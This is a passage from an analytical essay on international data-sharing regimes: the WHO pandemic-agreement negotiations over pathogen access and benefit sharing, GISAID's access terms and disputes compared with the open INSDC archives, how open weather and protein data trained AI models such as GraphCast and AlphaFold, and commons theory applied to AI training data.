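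They also disagreed about timing. Some countries, most of them rich, proposed that a government should notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential. The EU wanted to prevent governments from withholding a discovery because it posed no immediate risk. Others replied that scientists may find such a virus in remote wildlife, where it threatens nobody, and that governments should assess the risk first. According to *WHO: WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), one delegate from a developing country said their country could not accept a duty to share while rich countries refused contracts and benefits in the early stages of an outbreak.

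The November session lasted two weeks and also ended without agreement. Its Brazilian co-chair, Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported considerable progress on both access and benefits, and his French counterpart called the talks remarkably constructive, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Chairs usually describe talks positively, but the delegates Ramakrishnan spoke to after the September session had also found that session calm and productive. Negotiators plan further sessions in January, February and March.

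### Enforcing at access or at sale

The developing countries base their main argument on Article 12, which puts the sharing of pathogens and the sharing of benefits "on an equal footing". Munoz Tellez and Syam take this to mean that both duties must be equally binding. If a government must hand over a virus but a company can choose whether to give anything back, the annex would contradict the treaty. The South Centre (2026) took the same position in its own name in May and called for standard contracts as the system's "legal backbone".

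This reading of the treaty is persuasive, but it is less clear that making access conditional would get companies to sign. James Love of Knowledge Ecology International, which campaigns for wider access to medicines and knowledge, argues in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (2026) that offering a virus in exchange for a contract gives the WHO little leverage over a company that can get the virus elsewhere. The virus behind COVID-19 spread so widely that samples were easy to obtain. By late April 2026, nearly three dozen countries had also signed health agreements with the United States, outside the WHO system, to share samples and data in return for aid. The United States left the WHO in January 2026 and is unlikely to join the treaty.

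Love also thinks conditions on access would do harm. Scientists studying a new virus want to combine its sequence with clinical records, protein structures and data on animals and wastewater, often in open databases. A contract that follows each sequence and requires permission to pass it on makes this slow or impossible. AI adds to the difficulty because a model that proposes vaccine designs may have been trained on millions of sequences, and Love says nobody can prove which country's sequence led to a given design.

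He would instead have each government in the treaty enforce the duty by requiring any manufacturer that wants to register or sell a pandemic product in its territory to show a binding agreement with WHO. The rule would apply whether or not the company had used anything from the PABS system, so nobody would have to trace a sequence. A company that got a virus from another source would still need permission to sell its product in Germany, for example.

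A country that controls access to a virus has more leverage when the virus is hard to get elsewhere. Indonesia had leverage in 2006 because so many of the human H5N1 cases were there. A country with the first cases of a new disease may have the same leverage for a few weeks, until travellers carry the virus abroad or a laboratory posts the sequence. Withholding the virus would also do the most damage during those weeks.

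Munoz Tellez and Syam's case against the hybrid model also counts against their own solution. They expect companies to avoid contracts by using variants from the open route. If so, companies would also avoid a contracts-only system by using variants from countries outside it. They want a single route for everyone, but they accept that states have a sovereign right to share their pathogens openly. If a few states did so, or supplied the United States, that could be enough for companies to avoid the contracts.

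Enforcing at the point of sale also has a weakness, because in a pandemic a government would have to refuse a working vaccine whose maker had not signed with WHO. Few governments would do that to their own citizens, and manufacturers know it. The threat would be more credible if it also covered products that companies sell in normal times, when a delay would kill fewer people, but Love's text applies only to products for use against the pathogen in question. The rule would work well only if companies signed before the emergency, and the text sets no deadline for signing.

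Love's rule also needs large markets to adopt it, because a company might ignore Rwanda's rule but not the EU's. Love says the opposition has come from countries that don't want to enforce the 20% share or don't believe that others will. He concedes that governments could ignore the obligation, or override it for national security as some did during COVID-19, but says this is true of any PABS system. His rule would become more effective as more countries adopted it, especially if the donors who buy vaccines for poor countries also refused to deal with companies that hadn't signed.

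On balance, Love has the better argument about vaccines and drugs, because every manufacturer eventually needs permission to sell, but not all of them need a particular country's sample. Contracts on access can still do things that a rule on sales cannot, such as requiring credit for the scientists who found the virus and covering a foreign laboratory that learns a great deal from a sample but never sells a product.

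The two positions also overlap. Munoz Tellez and Syam want governments to make sure that companies in their territory accept the terms or sign with WHO, and to enforce those contracts. Love would let WHO keep access contracts, user registration and tracking where they prove useful. Both sides therefore want governments to put pressure on manufacturers. They disagree mainly about whether providers should hold back viruses and sequences until companies sign.

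If African governments shared everything now and relied on Love's rule, they would be trusting European governments to pass it later and to apply it in the middle of a pandemic. The threshold that was dropped from the March draft could reduce that risk. Governments could agree that the duty to share pathogens begins only when enough manufacturers have signed, or when enough large markets have made signing a condition of sale.

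## Can a database enforce its own terms of use?

Negotiators still disagree about whether users should have to accept a contract before they see a virus's sequence, but scientists have been able to choose either arrangement since 2008. They can deposit a sequence in open archives that anyone may copy, or in GISAID, a database for flu and other viruses that is run by a non-profit association in Munich and admits only registered users.

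The open archives are GenBank in the United States and its partners in Europe and Japan, which together form the International Nucleotide Sequence Database Collaboration (INSDC). Its advisers published its rules in 2002 (Brunak, Danchin and colleagues, in *INSDC Policy*). The INSDC attaches no conditions to any record and charges no fees. It expects users to cite the original submission, but it has no login, so it can't identify users who don't.

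### Why many laboratories preferred GISAID

In 2006, as H5N1 bird flu spread, 15 flu laboratories were quietly sharing sequences in a password-protected database, according to Science's *Control Issues* (2023). Many scientists feared that rivals would publish first, and some governments shared Indonesia's worry about vaccines.

GISAID was a response to both concerns. Its founders spent 18 months drafting terms with health authorities, flu researchers and drug companies, according to GISAID's *Database Access Agreement*. The table compares the INSDC's rules with the version of the agreement for GISAID's flu database (GISAID, 2011).

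| | INSDC | GISAID |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use the data | Anyone | Individuals who give their identity and accept the agreement |
| Credit | Cite the original submission | Name the laboratories that took and sequenced the sample |
| Collaboration | No duty | "Best efforts" to involve the laboratory that took the sample |
| Passing data on | Allowed | Only to other registered users |
| Use with another database | Allowed | Only with GISAID's authorisation |
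| Withdrawing access | No provision | Suspension without notice, or termination for any reason with 30 days' notice |

GISAID's terms give providers credit and a record of who has access, but no money or vaccines. A company may develop a vaccine from the data without paying anyone. Even so, the terms seem to have persuaded some reluctant governments to share data. In 2013, for example, China put its H7N9 sequences into GISAID on the day it told the WHO about the first three human infections, according to the 2021 news report *Scientists call for fully open sharing of coronavirus genome data*.

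During the COVID-19 pandemic, GISAID grew to about twice the size of the open archives. It held over 6 million COVID-19 sequences in December 2021, when GenBank had nearly 3 million (*The first three waves of the Covid-19 pandemic*). By late 2024, GISAID held over 16 million and GenBank over 8 million (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Trends and impacts of SARS-CoV-2 genome sharing*).

GISAID prefers to report that the average country shares 90% of its COVID-19 sequences only through GISAID (GISAID, *The average Nation shares 90% of its SARS-CoV-2 genetic sequence data exclusively*, 2026). This average counts Jersey, with one sequence, the same as the United States, with 5.4 million. The United States and the United Kingdom account for half of GISAID's 17.6 million sequences. If everything in GenBank were also in GISAID, only about half of GISAID's sequences would be exclusive to it.

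Nobody can count the overlap exactly, because the same genome may have a different identifier in each system and two identical sequences may come from different patients (*CoV-Seq, a New Tool for SARS-CoV-2 Genome Analysis and Visualization*). Some researchers have complained that GISAID collected sequences from public archives without marking them (*Web Resources for SARS-CoV-2 Genomic Database, Annotation, Analysis and Variant Tracking*), so not every entry shows that a laboratory chose GISAID. Laboratories that did choose it may have done so out of habit, since flu laboratories had used it for over a decade. The figures are good evidence that GISAID's terms did not deter laboratories, but weaker evidence that the terms attracted them.

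### Suspended accounts

GISAID gives accounts to individuals, not institutions, so that it can hold a named person responsible for any breach. In its answers to users, GISAID lists reasons for suspending an account, such as scraping that slows the system, making data available outside GISAID, and not replying to its compliance staff.

GISAID's best-known suspension was in March 2023. An international group of scientists had analysed sequences that the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC) collected at the Huanan market in Wuhan, and announced that the sequences supported a natural origin for COVID-19. Scientists affiliated with China CDC complained. GISAID asked the group for comment on 13 March and suspended their accounts on 21 March, while it was still investigating (GISAID, 2023). It reversed the ban shortly afterwards, as The Hindu reported.

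The Chinese data was no longer visible either. A GISAID spokesperson told The Hindu (2023) that this was up to the scientists who produced the data. A provider can ask GISAID to hide a record while the provider corrects it, but the INSDC keeps every record permanently accessible by its number. GISAID gives providers more control, including over data that others need to check a disputed finding.

### The data feeds

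Websites that track new variants need the whole collection, updated often. During the pandemic, GISAID supplied some of them with a custom data feed under a second contract. It had ended four of these feeds by January 2026. GISAID gives its reasons in *Facts surrounding data-related complaints, 20 January 2026* (2026) and says the people involved kept their ordinary accounts.

GISAID had heard that people without accounts were using data that existed only in its database. It traced the leak through uniquely marked records that it had added to an evolutionary biologist's feed, and its logs showed access from many locations, according to letters that GISAID (2026) released. Staff at a university laboratory had the biologist's password and called it "our credentials".

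Another feed supplied CoV-Spectrum, a variant-tracking site whose developer had promised to show only aggregate data. GISAID found that anyone could use a published key to retrieve a list of the mutations in each of more than 17 million genomes. Applying those mutations to a standard reference genome recreates the full sequence, and GISAID attached worked examples from Australia and Austria to its letter (GISAID (2026)). The site had said that nobody could download sequences in bulk. That may be literally true, since a list of mutations isn't a sequence, but the distinction gave providers little protection.

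GISAID had a weaker case against Outbreak.info, another tracking site. The site had agreed to update daily but went 37 days without an update while still downloading the data. Its developer blamed technical and staff changes and appealed, but GISAID's Compliance Board upheld the termination of its access in 2025 (GISAID (2026)). The site had broken its contract, but an out-of-date website does little harm to the laboratories whose rights GISAID protects.

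The fourth feed, which GISAID stopped updating on 1 October 2025, went to Nextstrain, a widely used site that draws family trees of viruses. GISAID first said its resources were limited, then pointed out that only 79 people had downloaded Nextstrain's regional data packages in seven months. Bedford and Neher (2025), in *Interruption to GISAID-based SARS-CoV-2 sequence analyses*, reply on Nextstrain's behalf that the packages were a by-product and that the feed's purpose was to update the public site, which they say had more than 36,000 visitors in the same seven months.

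GISAID offered to run Nextstrain's software itself and share the results. Nextstrain objected that it changes its software constantly and wants to keep its analyses separate from other people's. GISAID later said that the developer had accepted the offer in writing but never followed up. By February 2026 the two sides had stopped corresponding, and Nextstrain expected the feed to stay off permanently (Bedford and Neher (2026), in *Joint response to GISAID regarding termination of SARS-CoV-2 data feeds*). Nextstrain's developers and members of the other affected projects have jointly disputed GISAID's account.

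In earlier years, GISAID had accused Nextstrain of breaking its rules, for example by publishing sample dates and locations in 2020. Nextstrain says this was a misunderstanding and that it removed the data when asked. But GISAID did not cite a breach as its reason for ending the feed. It treats a feed as a privilege it may withdraw, so a service can lose its feed even if it follows the rules.

These cases show that GISAID can catch people who break its terms and stop supplying them, but it can't recover the data they already have. It sends letters demanding that former recipients delete the data and asking them to confirm that they have, but it has to take their word for it. The public also loses something when GISAID cuts off a recipient. Nextstrain still runs a version based on the open archives, but that version has large geographical gaps because many countries submit mainly to GISAID.

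### Who oversees GISAID

Scientists had complained about GISAID well before it cut the feeds. In Science's 2021 article *Critics decry access, transparency issues with key trove of coronavirus sequences*, a dozen of them described unexplained interruptions and threatening legal letters. Many would not give their names because they feared losing access.

Science's 2023 investigation, based on interviews with more than 70 people, found that GISAID's founder, Peter Bogner, largely controlled it and had no known background in research. The association did not have to publish accounts, and members of its scientific council said the council rarely met. The European Commission and other funders had pushed for more openness without success. Two researchers believed that a GISAID employee they had dealt with for years was Bogner using another name. GISAID said that questions about pseudonyms "border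 on the ridiculous" and did not answer them.

GISAID also has strong supporters, especially in smaller laboratories and developing countries. Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist who co-chaired its scientific council, credited Bogner's push for "equitable sharing" with helping scientists around the world. Angie Hinrichs, a computer scientist who had clashed with GISAID, said it had won the trust of people who had not been willing to share before. But she thought its dependence on one person was a "fatal flaw".

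In a statement on 13 April 2023, GISAID conceded that its governance had not kept up with its growth during the pandemic. It also said its funders required regular reports and that it applied its agreement equally to all users. GISAID formed a Compliance Board around 2022. According to GISAID's *Governance & Expertise*, the board's three members are retired professionals, including Francis Gurry, a former head of the UN's intellectual property agency.

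Users can appeal to the board, which explained its decision in the Outbreak.info case. But the board is one of GISAID's own bodies, and it also advises GISAID on the compliance matters it reviews. Users can also take a dispute to arbitration in Germany. However, a user who proved there that they had followed every rule could still lose access, because GISAID may end anyone's access for no reason with 30 days' notice.

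### What the terms mean for AI training

The INSDC's policy and GISAID's agreement predate the current interest in AI and don't mention it. This hardly matters for the INSDC, because it promises no restrictions on use "by any party". A developer may therefore train on everything in GenBank and sell or publish the model. But the INSDC leaves depositors to check that they have the right to submit their data, so a country could still have a claim against a scientist who broke a contract by depositing a sequence.

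GISAID's agreement is harder to apply to training. Registered users may analyse and "otherwise use" the data, which seems broad enough to include training. But when they publish results, they must credit the laboratories whose data they used and make their best efforts to involve those that took the samples. A developer who trained on millions of sequences could credit every laboratory, but could hardly collaborate with them all. The ban on using GISAID data "in connection with" another flu database might also prevent a developer from mixing GISAID's sequences with GenBank's, if a training set counts as a database.

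Whether a user may give the trained model to people without accounts depends mainly on the word "derivatives". GISAID's agreement lets users pass "Data" only to other registered users, and it defines data to include "derivatives or other enhancements". A model's parameters are derived from the data, so GISAID could argue that the restriction covers them. However, the agreement lists derivatives alongside annotations, corrections and updates, which are all improved versions of a record, unlike a model. The reading that excludes models seems more natural, but the text doesn't rule out the broader one.

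GISAID's contract with CoV-Spectrum also included a more precise test, nearly the same as the one in the 1995 weather agreement. It barred the site from serving data from which GISAID's records "can be reverse-engineered or reconstructed". That test would cover a model that reproduces its training sequences, but not one that has learned only general patterns.

GISAID has enforced this clause against a website, where it could show that the mutation lists recreated whole records. This would be harder to prove about a model. COVID-19 genomes differ in only a small fraction of their sequence, so a model could produce one that matches a real record without having memorised it. None of the four feed disputes was about a trained model, and the published letters contain the decisions of GISAID and its board, not an arbitrator's ruling.

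Even if the agreement does cover models, it binds only people who have accepted it. If a registered user published a model, GISAID could close that user's account, but an unregistered person who downloaded the model would not be bound. Closing the account might also be a weak penalty, because a developer who has finished training may not need GISAID again, unlike someone tracking variants, who depends on new data.

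### Limiting the gatekeeper's power

Think Global Health's *To Finish the Pandemic Agreement, WHO Needs a Trustworthy Viral Database* argues that countries can't build a shared system around a private body that can cut off access at will. It also criticises the open archives for anonymous downloads and a "near-total lack of governance". The claim about governance is too strong, since two committees govern the INSDC (DDBJ's *The International Nucleotide Sequence Database Collaboration (INSDC)*), but they can't tell a provider who has used its data.

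The article proposes that the WHO run a database with open but traceable access, and automatic access for services like Nextstrain. This would keep the registration that providers value and remove much of the gatekeeper's discretion. But it would give governments more influence over the database, and the article warns that they can block access or cut funding in a political dispute.

In a letter to *Nature* in August 2006, GISAID's founders proposed a simpler limit, under which scientists would share sequences among themselves first and the data would go into GenBank and its partner archives within six months. GISAID now refuses to pass data to any archive that allows anonymous access. The six-month rule would have given laboratories time to publish and prevented GISAID from holding the only copy for long. It would not have satisfied a government that wanted a lasting claim on vaccines, and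 Nextstrain would still have needed GISAID's permission to track this month's variants.

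## What has AI already gained from shared scientific data, and who benefited?

GISAID shares its sequences only with people who accept its terms, but weather records and protein structures went into archives that anyone can download. AI developers trained models on both without negotiating with the people who made the measurements.

### ERA5 and how a model learns from it

Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF produces for the European Union's Copernicus programme. Raw observations make awkward training data because stations open and close, instruments change and large areas have few readings. ECMWF therefore merges the observations with a physical model, a method called reanalysis:

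1. The model makes a forecast a few hours ahead from its last estimate of the atmosphere.
2. Software compares this forecast with the readings from those hours and corrects it, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable.
3. The model starts its next short forecast from the corrected estimate.

Repeating these steps for decades of weather produces a complete series of maps. ECMWF used its 2016 model for every year, so software improvements don't cause jumps in the record. But a complete map can hide gaps in the measurements. Mozaffari, Duarte and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information* that where readings were few, ERA5 is mostly the physical model's estimate, and that its rainfall figures come from the model's physics, not from rain gauges.

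Google DeepMind trained its GraphCast model on ERA5 maps from 1979 to 2017. GraphCast might receive the maps for midnight and 6 a.m. on a day in 1990 and predict the map for noon. The training software then compared the prediction with ERA5's own noon map and adjusted the model's parameters to reduce

average of w × (prediction − ERA5)²

over all places and variables, where the weight w allows for the area of each grid cell and for the type and height of the measurement. Later in training, GraphCast had to predict up to 12 steps in a row, or three days, from its own output. Nobody gave it the equations of physics.

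Mozaffari and colleagues argue that this kind of training favours regions with plenty of data, because errors there dominate the average. Their argument doesn't quite apply to ERA5, which has a value for every grid cell, so a cell in the Congo counts about as much as one of the same size in France. The bigger problem is that the ERA5 values models are trained to match are less likely to be correct in the Congo.

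### How the forecasts compare

*GraphCast* (2022) reports that the GraphCast model was more accurate than the best comparable physics-based forecasts on 90% of 1,380 measures and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute. Huawei's Pangu-Weather, also trained on ERA5, beat ECMWF's physics model on every variable its developers tested.

ECMWF then built its own model, AIFS, and has run it around the clock alongside its physics model since 25 February 2025 (*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, 2025). Ben Bouallègue, Janoušek and Olivetti found that AIFS predicted temperature better than the physics model at most places in the middle latitudes in summer 2025 (*Does better mean better forecasts for everyone?*, 2025).

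The first AI weather models are already out of date. In May 2026 ECMWF upgraded its physics model, which supplies the AI models' starting conditions. The upgrade improved the physics forecasts, but GraphCast and the existing version of AIFS got worse because their developers had fine-tuned them on the older system's output. Pangu-Weather barely changed. ECMWF retrained AIFS and stopped running GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and two other outside models (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026, *Farewell to the external AI models*). By then the German, Canadian and US weather agencies were running their own AI models. A weather service that adopts a free model therefore needs someone to keep it up to date.

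Google DeepMind also has a newer model, which predicts tropical cyclones three days ahead as well as earlier models did two days ahead, according to its *WeatherNext* (2026). The company trained it on global weather data and a historical record of nearly 5,000 storms. In 2025 it helped the US National Hurricane Center predict that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly and hit Jamaica.

### Why the models still need fresh observations

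An AI model can learn how weather develops from past records, but it still needs current conditions to make a forecast. According to ECMWF, the ensemble version of AIFS, which makes many forecasts to show the range of possible outcomes, starts from the physics system's estimate of the current atmosphere. That estimate depends on countries exchanging readings every day. If a balloon station closes, both the AI forecast and the conventional one start from a worse estimate.

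AI forecasts may be more sensitive than physics-based ones to a loss of observations. *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (Nath, Sow and colleagues, 2026) cites growing evidence that AI forecasts deteriorate at least as steeply when observations become sparser.

Some newer systems also use AI to estimate the current state of the atmosphere directly from observations. One of them, FuXi Weather, uses satellite data and no surface readings. *FuXi Weather* (2024) reports that over central Africa the system beat ECMWF's physics model on wind, temperature and air pressure at almost all forecast lengths, and that its forecasts stayed useful for ten days, against about two for ECMWF's. *HealDA* (2026), which presents a similar system, finds that scoring choices can shift a model's apparent skill by 12 hours or more, though that is much less than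 the gap reported for FuXi Weather. If FuXi Weather's result holds up, satellites can make up for some missing ground stations, but African countries would then depend even more on satellites that mostly belong to others.

### What Africa has gained

In the most useful test so far, Nath and colleagues compared three Google models with ECMWF's physics model on African rainfall. They corrected all four with the same statistical method and checked the results against three rainfall datasets. The AI models were about 5% better at the median, counting only places where the difference was statistically significant. Those places covered more than half of the map for some seasons and datasets but a quarter or less for others.

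The table gives their results for one of the three datasets, which was the most favourable to AI.

| Area and season | AI improvement over ECMWF's physics model |
|---|---|
| Congo Basin, all seasons | About 3–5% |
| Eastern and southern Africa, October to May | 7–10% |
| Around Cameroon and Gabon, June to September | Over 15% one day ahead, falling to 2–5% |
| Rainy areas above 2,000 metres | Little or none |

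Nath and colleagues suggest that sparse observations may limit how far AI can improve forecasts in the Congo Basin. In the June to September rainy season, the physics forecasts were better than the historical average for five to seven days, and the AI forecasts for seven to nine. Two extra days could matter to a farmer deciding when to plant.

Google's charity paid for the study, which tested Google's models, but had no say in its design or results. The gains are modest, so the funding is not a strong reason to doubt them.

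It is harder to tell whether AI is widening the gap between rich and poor countries. The gap was already large. Mozaffari and colleagues cite research showing that a seven-day temperature forecast in a rich country is more accurate than a one-day forecast in a poor one. They also cite a comparison in which AIFS improved forecasts more in wealthier and more densely populated regions. ECMWF's 2025 check of AIFS found only a weak link with wealth, but it covered a single season and left out the tropics, which include most of Africa.

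Masi and Balestriero (2025), in *SAFE*, tested six models trained on ERA5. At 12 hours ahead, four of the six did worst in low-income countries, but from two days ahead all six made larger errors in richer ones. The larger errors in richer countries probably have more to do with the weather than with the models. Temperature and pressure vary much more in Norway than in Gabon, so a forecast for Norway can have a larger error and still be more useful. The test also treated ERA5 as the truth, so it could miss errors that a model had learned from ERA5 in places with few stations.

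Access to the models has improved faster than the observations. The GraphCast parameters originally had a licence that banned commercial use, as a copy on Hugging Face's *DeepMind GraphCast* page shows. Google's licence for its weather models now allows any use with credit. In August 2026 Google DeepMind released its newer models, including a small version that runs in a free online notebook. ECMWF publishes the AIFS parameters too. An African weather service can therefore make a global forecast without a supercomputer if it can download the starting conditions.

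Others are paying to make such forecasts usable. The OpenAI Foundation is giving $60 million to six organisations, which aim to reach 100 million small farmers in Asia and East Africa within three years (*AI forecasting for smallholder farmers*, 2026). The foundation cites randomised trials in which farmers who received forecasts changed what and when they planted. China's weather agency has given Djibouti an AI warning system with a module for its port, and has installed a version in Ethiopia, according to Xinhua's *China's AI-driven MAZU platform boosts Africa's weather forecasting amid climate change* (2026).

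In *Can AI models help farmers in the face of uncertainty?*, Scoones (2026) doubts that better prediction will solve farmers' problems. Scoones argues that AI processes the same data with the same gaps, and that farmers will always need judgement because some uncertainty can't be removed. The trials are a good reply to the stronger form of this argument, since a forecast can be useful without being certain. But the target of 100 million is still a plan, and Scoones is right about the gaps in the data.

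### The Protein Data Bank and AlphaFold

Proteins carry out most of the tasks in living cells, and what a protein does depends largely on its three-dimensional shape. Scientists work out these shapes with X-rays or electron microscopes, and a single protein can take months or years.

Researchers have deposited experimentally determined protein structures in the Protein Data Bank since 1971. It was the first open digital archive in biology, and the US government has funded it continuously, according to *Updated resources for exploring experimentally-determined PDB structures and Computed Structure Models*. Partner archives in Europe, Japan and China help run it. The Japanese archive, which serves Asia and Oceania, handles about a fifth of new deposits (*Protein Data Bank Japan*).

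Scientists campaigned to make depositing structures a norm, and journals and grant agencies then made it a condition of publication, according to *FAIR data for optical tweezers experiments*. Like the funders of the Human Genome Project, the journals controlled something that scientists needed. The archive held over 230,000 structures by October 2025. Running it costs roughly $5 million a year, a small amount compared with the cost of the experiments, which were mostly publicly funded.

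Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned from these structures and from much larger public collections of protein sequences, which list each protein's building blocks in order. To predict a protein's shape, AlphaFold looks up related sequences from other species. If two positions tend to change together across these sequences, they probably touch when the protein folds. AlphaFold learned to turn such clues into the position of every atom by training on the known shapes in the Protein Data Bank.

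In 2020 AlphaFold 2 entered a contest to predict protein structures that laboratories had solved but not yet published. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100, and predictions that score around 90 are roughly as accurate as experimental results. The work won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Liang and Zardecki (2025), in *RCSB Protein Data Bank (PDB)*, say that the prizewinning work "depended critically on open access" to the archive. They work for the archive, but the claim is hard to dispute. *A practical guide to FAIR data management* notes that AlphaFold does worse on proteins with few known relatives and on highly variable ones such as antibodies, so gaps in its data also limit what it predicts well.

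DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's code in 2021 and later allowed commercial use of its parameters. It also opened a free database of predicted structures with a European public laboratory, which has grown from 300,000 structures to over 214 million. Laboratories without the money for an electron microscope can use the database to look up a likely structure for almost any catalogued protein. *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3*, a review, reports that more than 2 million people in 190 countries have used the database and cites benefits for health research in Africa.

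DeepMind shared less of AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to drugs and DNA. It announced the model in May 2024 without releasing the code, and offered only a website with a daily limit and a ban on commercial use. Many scientists protested. That November, DeepMind released the code for non-commercial use and let academics apply for the parameters. Its sister company, Isomorphic Labs, uses the technology to design drugs.

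The restrictions did not give DeepMind a monopoly, because the Protein Data Bank was still open to everyone. In the same month, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1, a similar model that companies may also use.

### Public value or private gain

Supporters of open release can point out that scientists who deposited protein structures in 1985 could not have set contract terms or a price for AI training, because they had no idea it would happen. If each depositor had limited the data to a stated purpose, DeepMind would have needed permission from thousands of laboratories, some of which no longer existed.

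For years ECMWF gave away ERA5 under Copernicus rules while charging for its forecasts. Technology companies used ERA5 to build competing forecasts, and ECMWF learned from them how to build AIFS. Pidduck and colleagues report that the Copernicus data store now delivers about 100 terabytes a day of ERA5 and other ECMWF data, roughly as much as ECMWF sends to its member states and paying customers.

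Critics reply that free data is worth most to those who can afford to use it. Mozaffari and colleagues note that only 32 countries host the very large data centres that AI companies rely on, and that the leading weather models come almost entirely from a few technology firms and from public centres in rich countries and East Asia. They fear that poorer countries will become consumers of models they can't inspect, control or adapt. Google's release of its models' parameters in August weakened that argument, since anyone may now adapt those models. But few countries could train a replacement if Google stopped releasing new ones.

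Each reading fits part of the evidence. The public got a great deal back, and open archives limited what any company could keep for itself, since a rival could train on the same data. This protected the public only because ECMWF and MIT, and not just private firms, had the money and skill to build alternatives. Neither archive required developers to give anything back, so what the public received from AlphaFold 3 depended on DeepMind's choices.

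The protein sequences also raise a question of fairness. Many come from open databases, and governments now ask commercial users of those databases to pay into the Cali Fund. A country whose microbes supplied some of the sequences can use AlphaFold's predictions for free, but so can everyone else, and the country has not been paid for its contribution.

The poorest providers of weather data have gained better forecasts but no reliable income for making observations. ERA5's licence lets people use the data for free if they credit the source. The OpenAI Foundation's grants fund producing forecasts and getting them to farmers, while SOFF, the UN fund that pays for weather stations, is still short of money. Nath and colleagues rank better observation networks first among the steps that would improve African forecasts, ahead of a better understanding of the AI models.

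## How far is AI training data like weather, genome and pathogen data?

ERA5 and the Protein Data Bank were already open when AI developers found a use for them. Most other kinds of training data have no such archive, and whether countries could build one depends on what made the older regimes hold. Their histories suggest five conditions:

- Mutual need: each party needs data that the others hold, preferably again and again.
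- Exclusion: holders can keep out people who don't accept the terms.
- Tracing: somebody can find out who used the data and for what.
- Concentration: a few bodies hold most of the data, so only a few have to agree.
- Low sensitivity: release does little harm to the people or countries that the data describes.

| | Weather observations | Human genomes | Genetic data from nature | Pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
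| Mutual need | High for forecasts beyond a few days | High while laboratories were assembling one genome, lower since | Low, as a similar gene may turn up elsewhere | High for seasonal flu, low for a company that already has the sequence |
| Exclusion | Possible, but against the rules for core data | None in open archives, strong under controlled access | Possible for samples, not for published sequences | Possible for samples early in an outbreak and for sequences in GISAID |
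| Tracing | Low | Low in open archives, moderate under controlled access | Low | Good for flu samples, partial for sequences |
| Concentration | High, with about one weather service per country | High, with a few large laboratories and archives | Low among providers | Fairly high, with national laboratories and a WHO network |
| Low sensitivity | Mostly | Yes for the reference genome, no for individuals | Mostly, though communities object to some uses | No |
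| Result so far | Countries share, if they can afford stations | Laboratories share, but controlled data has leaked | Scientists share sequences, but companies rarely pay | Flu contracts exist but no pandemic has tested them |

Weather services exchange core data without excluding or tracing anyone. They ask for nothing in return, so it hardly matters who the users are. The Cali Fund asks for money from companies that it can neither exclude nor trace, and it has collected almost none. Excluding and tracing users therefore seem to matter mainly when providers want something back, while mutual need and concentration help to get the data supplied. Flu vaccine makers, for example, pay the WHO because they need its network every year. But four regimes are too few to separate the effects of five conditions, especially because weather data does well on three of them at once.

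### Ostrom's commons

In *Beyond Markets and States*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (2009) classifies goods by how easily people can be kept from using them and how much one person's use leaves less for others. She counts weather forecasts and knowledge as public goods, which are hard to restrict and don't run out with use. A fishery is also hard to fence off, but it can run out. A theatre can turn people away, although one more spectator takes little from the others, so she calls it a toll good. By her scheme, the same virus sequence is a public good in GenBank and close to a toll good in GISAID.

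Ostrom's team screened more than 500 case studies, mostly of fisheries and irrigation systems. She hoped to find specific rules that worked everywhere, but gave up because successful groups had such different rules. The systems that lasted shared some broader features. They had clear limits on who could use the resource, and what people contributed was in proportion to what they received. Users had a say in changing the rules and could settle disputes quickly and cheaply. Monitors answered to the users, and penalties started low and rose for repeat offenders. In a later review of over 100 studies, two-thirds supported this pattern.

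The WMO gives its members a say in its decisions and monitors their stations, but has no penalties. GISAID has clear limits and monitors its users closely, but it can close an account without notice, and its own board hears appeals. Web scraping has almost none of these features.

Her findings apply only partly to data, because fishers have to stop one another from taking too much, while a data regime has to persuade people to contribute enough. One of her experiments is still relevant. Eight people each decided how heavily to use a shared resource, and when they couldn't talk, they overused it even more than theory predicts for selfish players. When they could talk, they cut back and earned more, although nobody enforced their promises. Weather services have been talking to each other since the nineteenth century, but millions of website owners have no forum for doing so.

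### Barrett's suppliers

In the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett instead asks how many countries have to contribute before everyone benefits. For a "weakest link" good, every country must contribute. A disease, for example, isn't eradicated while one country still has it. For a "best shot" good, one supplier is enough, as when American researchers developed polio vaccines that the whole world used. Goods where contributions add up, such as cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, fall in between.

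Each weather station mostly adds to the accuracy of forecasts, so a missing one makes them worse but doesn't ruin them. The reference human genome depended more on the single best effort, because one finished sequence served everybody. For pathogen data, what matters changes as an outbreak grows. Spotting an outbreak early depends on the weakest link, and Barrett gives the example of SARS, which spread around the world within weeks after China concealed it. Once a virus is widespread, a vaccine maker needs only one good sequence, and it doesn't much matter who supplies it.

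General web text is also close to a best-shot good. Anyone can train on Common Crawl, and no model depends on any one website in it. A site owner acting alone therefore has almost no bargaining power when withholding a page.

Barrett also explains when one party will supply a good alone. Let C be the good's cost and B₁ the benefit to the party that gains most. If B₁ is greater than C, that party will probably pay for the good by itself. If B₁ is less than C but everyone's combined benefits exceed C, the good is worth having, but the parties will supply it only if they coordinate.

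Speech recordings in languages with little digital material are an example. Suppose a usable collection costs $2 million. A company will pay for it if it expects to earn $5 million from speakers of the language, but not if it expects only $500,000, even if the country's clinics, schools and radio stations would together gain another $3 million. A group of governments could fund such recordings, much as donors fund weather stations in poor countries.

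### Funders and professional norms

Perhaps the five conditions matter less than who pays the scientists, or what scientists expect of one another. The Human Genome Project supports both explanations, since its main funders could insist on daily release and worm biologists were already used to sharing. Maxson Jones and colleagues also describe other historians' explanations, including the free-software culture of American universities.

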